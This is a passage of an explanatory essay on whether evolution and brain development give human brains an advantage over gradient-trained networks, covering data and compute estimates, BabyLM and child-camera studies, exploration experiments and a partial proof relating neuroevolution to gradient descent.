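# Do evolution and brain development give human brains an advantage that gradient-based training lacks?

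## What is being compared when a brain is set against a trained network?

Human brains and artificial neural networks are both networks of simple units, and the behaviour of both depends largely on how strongly those units are connected. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell, or neuron, as a logic device that is either on or off. Their attempt to describe the nervous system laid the foundation for artificial networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). But the two kinds of network get their connection strengths in very different ways. Natural selection shaped the human genome over hundreds of millions of years. The genome directs the growth of each brain, which then keeps adjusting its own wiring for a lifetime. An artificial network usually starts with random connection strengths, which a computer adjusts until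 the network does its task well.

Evolution and brain development, like gradient-based training, search for good settings of a network. Researchers disagree about whether the biological search has an advantage that training cannot match with more data and computing power. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the biological process should be compared with which part of training.

### How a network learns

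An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A popular function, as *Deep learning for computational biology* explains, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. A weight is a rough counterpart of the strength of a synapse, the junction at which one brain cell influences another. Training also requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its task.

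Gradient descent can be worked through by hand for a single neuron with one input *x*, a weight *w* and a bias *b*, whose output is *wx + b*. In this example, the right answer for the input 2 is 7, and training starts from *w* = 1 and *b* = 0. The output is 2, which is 5 too low, so the loss is 25 if it is defined as the square of the error. Raising *w* by 0.001 raises the output to 2.002 and lowers the loss to about 24.98, so the loss falls about 20 times as fast as *w* rises. Raising *b* by 0.001 instead lowers the loss to about 24.99, a ratio of about 10. These two slopes, −20 and −10, make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope, in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 0.01, *w* goes from 1 to 1.2 and *b* from 0 to 0.1, which raises the output to 2.5 and lowers the loss to 20.25. Training repeats this step many times, on many examples.

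Nudging parameters one at a time is practical with two parameters, but with a billion, a single gradient would take a billion runs of the network. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward run and one backward run. It starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is easy to compute (here −10, twice the error of −5), and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. The slope for each weight is the slope at the neuron it feeds multiplied by the signal that came in along that connection, which in the example is −10 × 2 = −20. Working out which parameters were responsible for an error is called credit assignment, and backpropagation is one method of doing it.

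Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning adjusts the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning adjusts it according to a reward for good results. Developers then usually freeze the parameters. The finished model can still learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these examples do not change the parameters.

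### How a brain comes about

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of the variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. A crude version of selection could solve the toy problem above. It would start with two altered copies of the neuron, one with *w* = 1.1 and *b* = −0.1 and a loss of 24.01, the other with *w* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 and a loss of 26.01. It would discard the worse copy, make new random variations on the better one, and repeat. This procedure never computes a slope, although under certain assumptions a population moves, on average, in the direction of the gradient of fitness (expected reproductive success).

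The toy version gives selection an unrealistic advantage by letting it act directly on *w* and *b*. Real evolution acts on a brain's wiring only through the genome, and a mammal's genome is far too small to list every connection, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador stresses in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). The genome instead encodes rules for wiring, and development is the process in which those rules, together with activity and experience, build a brain. Part of this process resembles selection within a single body. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes mechanisms in the forming nervous system that produce local variation and then select among the variants. Experience continues to change the brain after birth by altering the strength of existing connections (synaptic plasticity) and by adding or removing connections and neurons (structural plasticity).

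The effects of inherited rules and experience are hard to separate, but some cases come close. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and Zador reports that pups reared by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. More often, both inheritance and experience contribute. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map of space the first time a young pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to form a map is innate, but the map's content is new for every environment.

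Neuroscientists and engineers mean different things by "learning", and Zador warns that the difference causes confusion. To a neuroscientist, learning is a lasting change in behaviour that results from an animal's own experience. Engineers use the word whenever regularities are extracted from data and stored in a network's parameters, even regularities that an animal would have inherited.

### Two ways to match evolution to training

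Biology has an outer loop, evolution, which runs over generations and sets up a learner, and an inner loop, the learning an individual does in its lifetime. Network training also has several stages, which can be matched to these loops in more than one way.

| In biology | Evolution as pretraining | Evolution as set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Pretraining by gradient descent | Engineers' choice of architecture, loss and learning rule |
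| Genome | Pretrained parameters | Training code |
| Learning in a lifetime | Fine-tuning, or learning from a prompt | The whole training run |
| Experience to count against the training data | That of all the ancestors | That of one person |

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman defends the view of evolution as pretraining. Networks are familiarly contrasted with people because they have a separate training phase, train on several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads, need large datasets to acquire a skill that a person gets from an explanation, and can abruptly lose one skill while training on another. Buckman argues that these contrasts come from comparing training with human learning instead of with evolution. Like training, evolution was slow and resource-intensive, compressed a vast amount of experience into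 a compact store, and could lose old abilities. Buckman compares human learning with in-context learning, since both are quick, need few resources, and take in experience as a stream.

The blogger gibipara92 had made a similar case in 2021, arguing that a two-year-old who can recognise all dogs after seeing two has also seen millions through the eyes of its ancestors. This was a response to the complaint that a network needs thousands of examples to do the same. According to gibipara92, evolution and gradient descent work in almost entirely different ways but play a similar role. Both distil a great deal of experience into an efficient learner with the right inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. One objection is that nobody's ancestors saw a smartphone. The blogger replies that people design phones for human hands and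 eyes, which is a fair answer for phones but would be hard to extend to algebra.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pretraining is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in, like that of a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes. Patel objected that evolution provides a method for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the point was subtle and answered that pretraining stores facts and, separately, builds the internal circuits that make in-context learning possible. Building circuits resembles evolution much more than storing facts does. Buckman also concedes a weak spot in the comparison, since the largest models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and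 a model at the start of a session can do far more than a newborn baby.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that evolution's role was to set up the brain's learning. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the general abilities of a human mind.) Byrnes compares the genome to the code that an engineer writes to train a game-playing program, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained program. Engineers therefore take the role of evolution. Byrnes expects this to last because learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, so people can design them by hand, and they take a lot of computation to run. Automated search is better suited to programs that take little computation to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that labels photographs. Byrnes adds that people keep learning while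 they think, so a brain with its learning switched off would be like an amnesiac, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered with fixed parameters. Byrnes noted that GPT-3 was itself a learner of sorts, produced by automated search, but set this exception aside as the wrong type of learning. The exception matters more now because in-context learning has grown since then.

Other writers have described what the set-up consists of. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions (called losses here), which differ between brain regions and change over development. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, written in June 2026, Patel similarly argues that evolution found good loss functions and hyperparameters (the handful of settings that govern a training run), while the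 parameters themselves are trained within a lifetime. Samuel Knoche applies the idea to driving, describing a teenager who passes the test after thirty hours as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". In this comparison, childhood is the pretraining, and the teenager's ancestors are left out.

Whether evolution counts as pretraining or as set-up can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose that a child and a network reach the same command of a language, but the child hears only a small fraction of the words. If evolution was pretraining, the child was born with most of the learning already done, and the network needs the extra text to catch up. If evolution was set-up, both learners started untrained, and the child has far better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs far less data to reach the same level. In that case, the child's advantage comes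 from its architecture, loss or learning rule, and gradient training as now practised lacks something.

Some reject the choice between the set-up scheme and the pretraining scheme. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further and treats pretraining as in-context learning whose context is the entire training set, so that the stages differ only in how fast they update. These views describe current models well but are less useful for deciding whose experience to count. The set-up scheme is more convincing about content, because a genome cannot hold a trained brain's connection strengths, but the pretraining scheme is right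 that a network starting from random numbers lacks a great deal that a newborn has. Patel also points out that even after pretraining, when models should have caught up, they still need far more examples than an educated person to acquire one more skill, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on ancestors' experience.

### The claim, the reply and three tests

The strongest claim for the brain is that selection and development produce networks that gradient descent, starting from random numbers, would not reach with any feasible amount of data and computing. Zador comes close to this claim, arguing that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so closely fitted to human capacities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". In the same way, an aeroplane outflies a bird on most measures but cannot dive into the water and catch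 a fish. Zador doubted that scaled-up versions of 2019's methods would match even a mouse, and wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning.

The part about language and reasoning no longer holds. In a November 2025 interview with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, Patel said that models were obviously better than the average human at language, mathematics and coding. Progress on physical skills has been slower. Patel wrote in June 2026 that millions of hours of demonstrations had not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks, although a person learns to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

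Sutskever's own version of the claim is about learning, and the models' progress weakens it less. Evolution may well explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years, but mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, Sutskever reasons, the cause is probably some fundamental principle of learning and not an elaborate inheritance, and people "might have just better machine learning, period". He also cautions that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the advantage comes from computing power rather than better learning.

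The reply is that data and compute (the amount of calculation) account for the gap. Amodei has held a version of this view since 2017 under the name "Big Blob of Compute". His hypothesis is that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run. Amodei accepts that models need far more text than people do and calls this a genuine puzzle, but guesses that it probably does not matter. Zador provides some historical support for this side, noting that the networks of 2019 were very similar to those of three decades earlier and that much of the improvement came from faster computers and larger datasets. But Amodei's list includes a good objective, which is what Patel credits evolution with finding, so the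 two sides are closer on this point than they first appear.

"Advantage" can mean three things here, and a combination lock illustrates each of them.

- **Difference of reach.** One search arrives at solutions that the other would not find with any realistic budget. Picture a lock with three dials of ten digits that gives no sign until all three are right. Turning one dial a little changes nothing, so a method that follows slopes has no slope to follow and stays where it began. Trying codes at random will usually open the lock within a few thousand attempts.
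- **Difference of rate.** Both searches arrive, but the cost of one grows faster as problems get harder. Let the lock click whenever a dial is right. Someone who hears the clicks needs at most 30 tries for three dials and 100 for ten. Someone who cannot hear them faces a thousand codes for three dials and ten billion for ten.
- **Difference of budget.** The gap closes when both sides get the same data and compute. Two people with equally good hearing work on identical locks, but one has a minute and the other an hour.

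Sutskever's interview gives everyday examples of the last two, rate and budget. The example of rate involves a value function, which is a running estimate of how well one is doing, such as a learner driver's sense of having taken a corner badly. Sutskever says that anything training can do with a value function it can also do without one, but more slowly. If so, a value function could make a difference of rate but not of reach. The example of budget is the researchers of the 1990s, who had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly.

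A single comparison at equal data and compute can reveal a difference of budget, but detecting a difference of rate requires measuring both sides at several levels of difficulty and comparing how quickly their data and compute needs grow. Patel refers to a difference of rate when writing that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". A difference of reach is the hardest to establish, because a search that has failed so far might succeed with ten times the budget, and a large enough difference of rate looks like a difference of reach in practice, as the ten-dial lock does to someone who cannot hear the clicks. Comparing the two sides at equal budgets also requires agreement on what to count for each. Whether the brain's count begins at birth or with its first ancestors depends on whether evolution is treated as set-up or as pretraining.

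## Do people learn from less data and computation than networks do?

A ten-year-old has heard far fewer words than a large language model has read, and the child's brain has probably done less computing than the largest training runs. Both statements depend on starting the count at birth. All the totals are rough estimates, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but most of the gaps are larger than that.

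### Adding up a childhood

Children hear about 50 million words by the age of five, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). At the same rate, they hear 100 million by age ten. The leading AI companies rarely disclose how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, its 2025 family of models, on 36 trillion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, so this is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 for every word a ten-year-old has heard. The ratio has grown quickly. It was well over 10,000 to one between Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and a 13-year-old, according to BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears.

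The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns over a hundred languages, several programming languages and a lot of law and medicine. A network would not need 27 trillion words to learn English as well as a ten-year-old. The ratio also leaves out everything the child sees.

Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or 1.2 million bytes. A child awake for twelve hours a day is awake for about 160 million seconds in ten years, so one eye sends about 200 trillion bytes in that time. Qwen3's training text comes to about 140 trillion bytes, at four bytes per token, so by this measure the child and the model receive similar amounts of data. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar calculation in 2024 to argue that text contains too little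 information to learn about the world from. But what we see at one moment is mostly the same as what we saw the moment before. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight cannot be the main reason children can learn from so few words.

The usual starting point for comparing computation is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to match the brain's performance. One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross synapses every second by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. Ten years contain about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, so a ten-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with 3 × 10²³ as a middle figure. The research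 group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the largest total then known. That is about 1,600 times the middle figure for the child and 16 times the highest figure. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger still.

Counting the computation done by evolution reverses the result. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation nervous systems had done over evolutionary history. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals with neurons were alive at a typical moment, that most were tiny and their nervous systems did about as much computation as a nematode worm's (10⁴ operations a second), and that this went on for roughly a billion years, or some 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying these numbers gives 10⁴¹ operations.

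| What is counted | Child of ten | Large model | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹³ | Model, 270,000 times |
| Bytes, including one eye's vision | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | About equal |
| Operations since birth | 3 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Model, 1,600 times |
| Operations, including evolution | 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Child, 200 trillion times |

Cotra's figure could be too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. It could also be too high because it includes vast numbers of worms that were not our ancestors, although selection did depend on the animals that failed to reproduce as well as those that succeeded. A stricter count would follow a single line of descent. Even if every ancestor in that line had a modern human brain, the total would be 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁶, or 10³¹ operations. This is ten billion times less than Cotra's figure but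 still 20,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

People need less data and computation than networks do if evolution counts as set-up, but they have had far more of both if it counts as pretraining. We can infer little from that larger total about how much of evolution's computation benefits a newborn, because all of it had to pass through a small genome.

### Giving animals and networks the same experience

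Totals like these compare learners that studied different things and ended up with different knowledge. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University avoids this problem by controlling everything an animal sees. The researchers move a chick from a dark incubator to a chamber where the only object is a shape on a screen, rotating through a 60-degree range of views. Chicks imprint, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they meet. After about a week, the researchers show the familiar object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar one on another, and time how long the chick stays near each. Chicks recognise their object from the new angles.

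In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They trained networks on those images, without labels, to respond similarly to images that came close together in time. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so they did not need more visual data than the chicks.

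The match was imperfect, though. A network cannot walk towards a screen, so the researchers tested what it had learned by training a small classifier on labelled images, help that chicks don't get. The network also went through its images repeatedly and in any order. But the chick's visual system had already been developing in the egg, whereas the network started with random parameters.

A harder test by the same group favoured the chicks. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024) describes chicks reared with one object in front of one background, then tested with the object on different backgrounds. This time the networks controlled artificial chicks that moved around a virtual chamber and took the same test as the animals, without a classifier trained on labels. All the real chicks still recognised the object, but none of the artificial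 ones did, because they had learned the object and its background as a single picture. The real chicks must have had some way of separating objects from their surroundings that the networks did not learn from the images alone. An inherited bias is the obvious explanation, but a better learning rule would produce the same result.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about one per cent of the child's waking life. The network learned to match frames with what adults were saying at the time, a total of 37,500 utterances. Given a word and four frames from the same child's recordings, it picked the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network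 trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per cent. But the child-trained network scored only 35 per cent with photographs of objects on plain backgrounds. It also received the speech as written words, so it did not have to find where one word ends and the next begins, which is a large part of an infant's task.

Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without language or labels. Their best networks reached on average 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. This shows that a few hundred hours of ordinary life contain enough to learn many visual categories without much built-in knowledge. It is very uncertain how much more video a network would need to match a person. In 2021 Orhan extrapolated from smaller runs and estimated a million to a billion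 years. In 2023, after letting network size and image sharpness increase with the amount of data, Orhan estimated 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. The data had not become richer, so the earlier estimate was high mostly because the networks were too small and the images too blurred.

The main successor to these studies is BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera recordings from many families. Long and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and found that networks improved with more of the video but still did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially in vision. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which uses the speech from BabyView, separates the amount of input from its composition and its similarity to the test material. That separation matters for all of this research because a network can score well simply because the test resembles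 its training material.

### A child's ration of words

BabyLM is the largest attempt to train models on about as much language as people experience. In its Strict track, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, and in Strict-Small on at most 10 million, about as many as a child hears in a year. The most common test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs from it by a single mistake. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

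GPT-BERT, the winner of the 2024 competition, has the best result in the review by Bazin and colleagues. It got 81 per cent right after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and their majority verdict scores 96. If another tenfold increase in text added another four or five points, GPT-BERT would match individual adults at about a billion words. Children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after 50 million words, so the network would need roughly 20 times as many. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, but it is still much more informative than the ratio of 270,000 because it compares the words needed for the same skill.

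Some constructions do not follow this trend. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to settle on the right grammar unless inborn constraints rule out the alternatives, and linguists have collected constructions that seem to support his argument. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model (a 2019 OpenAI design) trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of such constructions. Similar models did hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million. This is what one would expect if children bring something that the networks lack. But larger networks might still succeed, and Bazin and colleagues conclude only that BabyLM has not refuted Chomsky. Wilcox and the other organisers of BabyLM (2025) are more positive. They hold that models can learn robust generalisations about language from as much text as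 a human encounters, although not yet in a psychologically plausible way.

The 2025 competition received 32 models. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the main track, called Strict, beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. GPT-BERT scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry scored 58.4. On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words or fewer came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trains its Llama models on trillions of words, so learning the grammar that BLiMP tests apparently takes only a small part of that text. On GLUE, which tests language understanding, all the small models scored well below both people and Llama.

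Charpentier and colleagues also tried testing the models by prompting them with examples, but training on so little text did not produce reliable in-context learning, the ability that makes large models look like quick learners. They cite earlier research that found the circuits for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times what a child hears by age ten.

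For 2026 the organisers added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and allowed entrants in the English tracks to use paired images or feedback from a larger teacher model. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, which describes one team's entries, reports 127 entries on the Strict-Small leaderboard and a score of 37.38 for the GPT-2 baseline. The top score on 8 September 2026 was 42.25, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026). Their model came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that planned and ran the research by itself. These scores average nine measures, two of which test how closely a model resembles human readers and learners rather than how skilled it is. Among ten leading entries, BLiMP scores ranged from 67 to 73 per cent, while scores for everyday physical common sense ranged from 36 to 41 per cent, close to the 37.5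 per cent expected from guessing. A child who had heard only a year's worth of words would not do well on such questions either. The best English BLiMP score on the multilingual track was 80.75 per cent at the time of *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), still below GPT-BERT's older result.

Several features of the competition make the comparison with children uncertain:

- **The text is only partly what children hear.** Transcribed speech makes up 58 per cent of the standard collection, and the rest is written. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from speech addressed to children, which suggests that the networks use their input differently from the way children do.
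- **Networks read everything several times.** The rules now allow ten passes, so a model on the Strict track may process a billion words. Children hear each sentence once, though they may go over it again in memory.
- **A teacher brings in outside knowledge.** A teacher model has read far more than 100 million words, and its feedback passes on some of what it learned.
- **The networks do very little computing.** A common formula puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which gives about 10¹⁸ operations. At the lowest rate in Carlsmith's range, a five-year-old's brain has done 1.6 × 10²¹, over a thousand times as many.

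A child's brain uses far more computation than these networks do, an advantage that is seldom mentioned. Much of a brain's work goes into seeing and moving, but even one per cent of the middle estimate of its computation would be over a thousand times GPT-BERT's total. BabyLM matches the amount of data but not the computation, so its results cannot show whether a child's advantage comes from learning better or from using more computation.

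### Can computation make up for missing data?

Other researchers have fixed the amount of data and increased the computation, because the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year while the stock of web text grows by 3 per cent (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*). The simplest way to use more computation on the same text is to train on it again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, after which the benefit faded. With too many passes a network overfits, meaning that it memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones.

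Kim and colleagues delayed overfitting by strengthening weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. With 200 million tokens, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolating to unlimited networks of unlimited size, they estimated that the gain would level off at the equivalent of 5.17 times as much text. A single small network trained on the original text and text generated by eight other networks kept 83 per cent of the gain from combining those eight.

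By June 2026 the saving in data had more than doubled. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, close to the number of words a child hears by the age of seven or eight. Their method saves a copy of the network every two passes through the text, then raises the step size so that the network moves away and settles on a different solution. Each new copy learns from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. The method then combines the copies, giving more weight to those that improve the joint prediction. After 960 passes in total, the combination predicted new text as well as a standard baseline would with about 12.9 times the data. On three sets of questions, it did as well as the baseline would with 16 times the data. It still answered only 49 per cent of a set of multiple-choice school science questions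 correctly, where guessing would give about 25.

These multiples depend on the baseline, and an ordinary training recipe that wasn't designed for scarce data is easy to improve on. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found large gains from simple changes, such as using fewer examples for each parameter update and cutting the text into new sequences on every pass. For a network with 1.5 billion parameters, the useful number of passes rose from 8 to 32. But these small updates have to happen one after another, so adding processors does not help much, and time may limit large models before computation does. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of unique text could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

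A network can also use more computation per word by looping, which sends a signal through the same layers several times before the network produces an output. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reports that networks trained this way from the start reached a given quality with less text and, in the range tested, less total computation. Adding loops to an already trained network is less effective. In *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), looped models eventually beat ordinary ones when both were given the same number of additional tokens, but never when both were given the same amount of additional computation.

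A 13-fold saving is small compared with a ratio of 270,000, but it is close to the 20-fold gap in grammar estimated from the BabyLM results. We can't assume it would close that gap, because GPT-BERT is already more efficient than the baseline in *q0*, and a gain in predicting text may not carry over to grammar. But BabyLM's limit of ten passes rules out this way of closing the gap, so its results don't show the best that gradient training can do with a child's words.

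The experiments also bear on whether people improve faster than networks as data grows, or only have a larger computation budget. Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at almost the same rate for all their methods as the data grew. The improved methods save a constant proportion of the data, which shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. If people are on a steeper curve, as Patel suggests, more computation of this kind would not let networks catch up on harder tasks. But no one has measured the human curve in comparable units, and there are only a few data points, such as the five-year-old's syntax after 50 million words.

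The size of the network may matter too. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) speculates that brains generalise well because they have so many parameters relative to the data they receive, but rates the idea as unlikely to be right. A brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, or about a million for every word heard by the age of ten. The largest networks in Kim and colleagues' experiments had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio usually recommended, and with enough weight decay, results were still improving at that size. Training a network of 10¹⁴ parameters on 100 million words would take less than 10²³ operations per pass through the data, under a thousandth of the total used to train Grok 4, though fitting it in memory would be a serious problem. Until someone trains a network closer to that size, a difference in computing budget could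 still explain part of the child's lead.

### Do children learn in a different way?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that the main difference between children and language models is how they learn, not how many words or operations they use. Mindscape's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking* (2025) summarises Gopnik's view that children explore, while adults mostly exploit what they already believe about the world. A child pulls, drops and mixes things to find out what causes what, whereas a language model learns from what other people have already written. Gopnik compares AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and persuade the villagers to add vegetables and meat. In this comparison, the AI companies bring the algorithm, and the public supplies the text, the ratings and the clever prompts. Gopnik prefers this story to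 that of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control. The John Templeton Foundation quotes Gopnik as calling the golem tale "not the correct story".

In one of Gopnik's experiments, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), machines on a screen lit up when certain combinations of blocks were on top of them, and each machine followed a different rule. Four-year-olds worked out the machines by experimenting for a few trials, whereas GPT-3 failed when given a written description of the same events. In a later study, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children and language models which object could replace a missing tool. For drawing a circle without a compass, the right choice was a round-bottomed teapot, and the tempting wrong choice was a ruler, which is associated with compasses but doesn't help. Children aged three to seven were right about 85 per cent of the time, while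 the language models ranged from 8 per cent to about 75.

Exploration could make learning much faster. Suppose a dial has 1,000 positions, and a lamp is lit when the dial is above some hidden point and unlit when it is below. Someone who can choose where to turn the dial can try the middle, discard half the positions and repeat, finding the point in 10 tries. Someone who only watches the dial turn to random positions has to wait until it has stopped both just above and just below the point, which typically takes over a thousand turns. With a million positions, choosing takes 20 tries and watching takes over a million.

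The usual reply is that gradient-trained systems can explore too, because exploration is a way of collecting data, not of adjusting a network. Reinforcement learning already lets a network act and learn from the results. So far, however, the evidence that interaction reduces the amount of data needed is weak. In BabyLM's 2025 interaction track, a GPT-2 network that wrote continuations and received corrections from a teacher scored 37.3 overall, against 36.2 for the same design trained on text alone. Having one's writing corrected is very different from handling blocks, but Wood's artificial chicks moved about freely and still didn't learn what the real ones did. Exploration helps only if the learner chooses informative things to do, and Gopnik mainly claims that children are good at this.

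The other reply is that models have improved since GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Gopnik's light-up machines now have a much harder counterpart, ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need, so wasted moves lower it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

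Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. The March scores therefore did not show a difference of reach. The models now pick up unfamiliar rules from a few actions, which is much of what Gopnik's four-year-olds did with the blocks.

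The models still needed an immense amount of training before they could learn a new game in so few moves. Developers can also practise on the public games and on games they make themselves, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with this type of puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in the two setups differed by 30 points, which shows that the score depends heavily on the software around the model. A person playing the same game draws on a childhood of exploration and whatever evolution supplied, and the count of moves includes neither.

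## Is natural selection a kind of gradient descent?

Evolution's 10⁴¹ operations far exceed those of any training run, but they give it less of an advantage if natural selection uses computation less efficiently than backpropagation. When its random changes are very small, selection follows the same path on average as gradient descent, even though it never computes a slope. We can therefore compare how much computation the two need, and identify the features of real evolution that gradient descent lacks.

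### From random mutations to a gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) proved this for a single network that mutates repeatedly. Each mutation adds an independent random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. If the loss does not rise, the network keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the network keeps the mutation with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*) and otherwise returns to its old parameters. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule. A larger *β* makes selection stricter, from accepting every mutation when *β* is zero to rejecting every mutation that raises the loss when *β* is infinite.

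The proof has four steps:

1. For a small mutation, Δ*U* is close to a simple sum, in which each parameter's change is multiplied by that parameter's slope.
2. Mutations that lower the loss always pass. Those that raise it pass with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), which is close to 1 − *β*Δ*U* when *β*Δ*U* is small.
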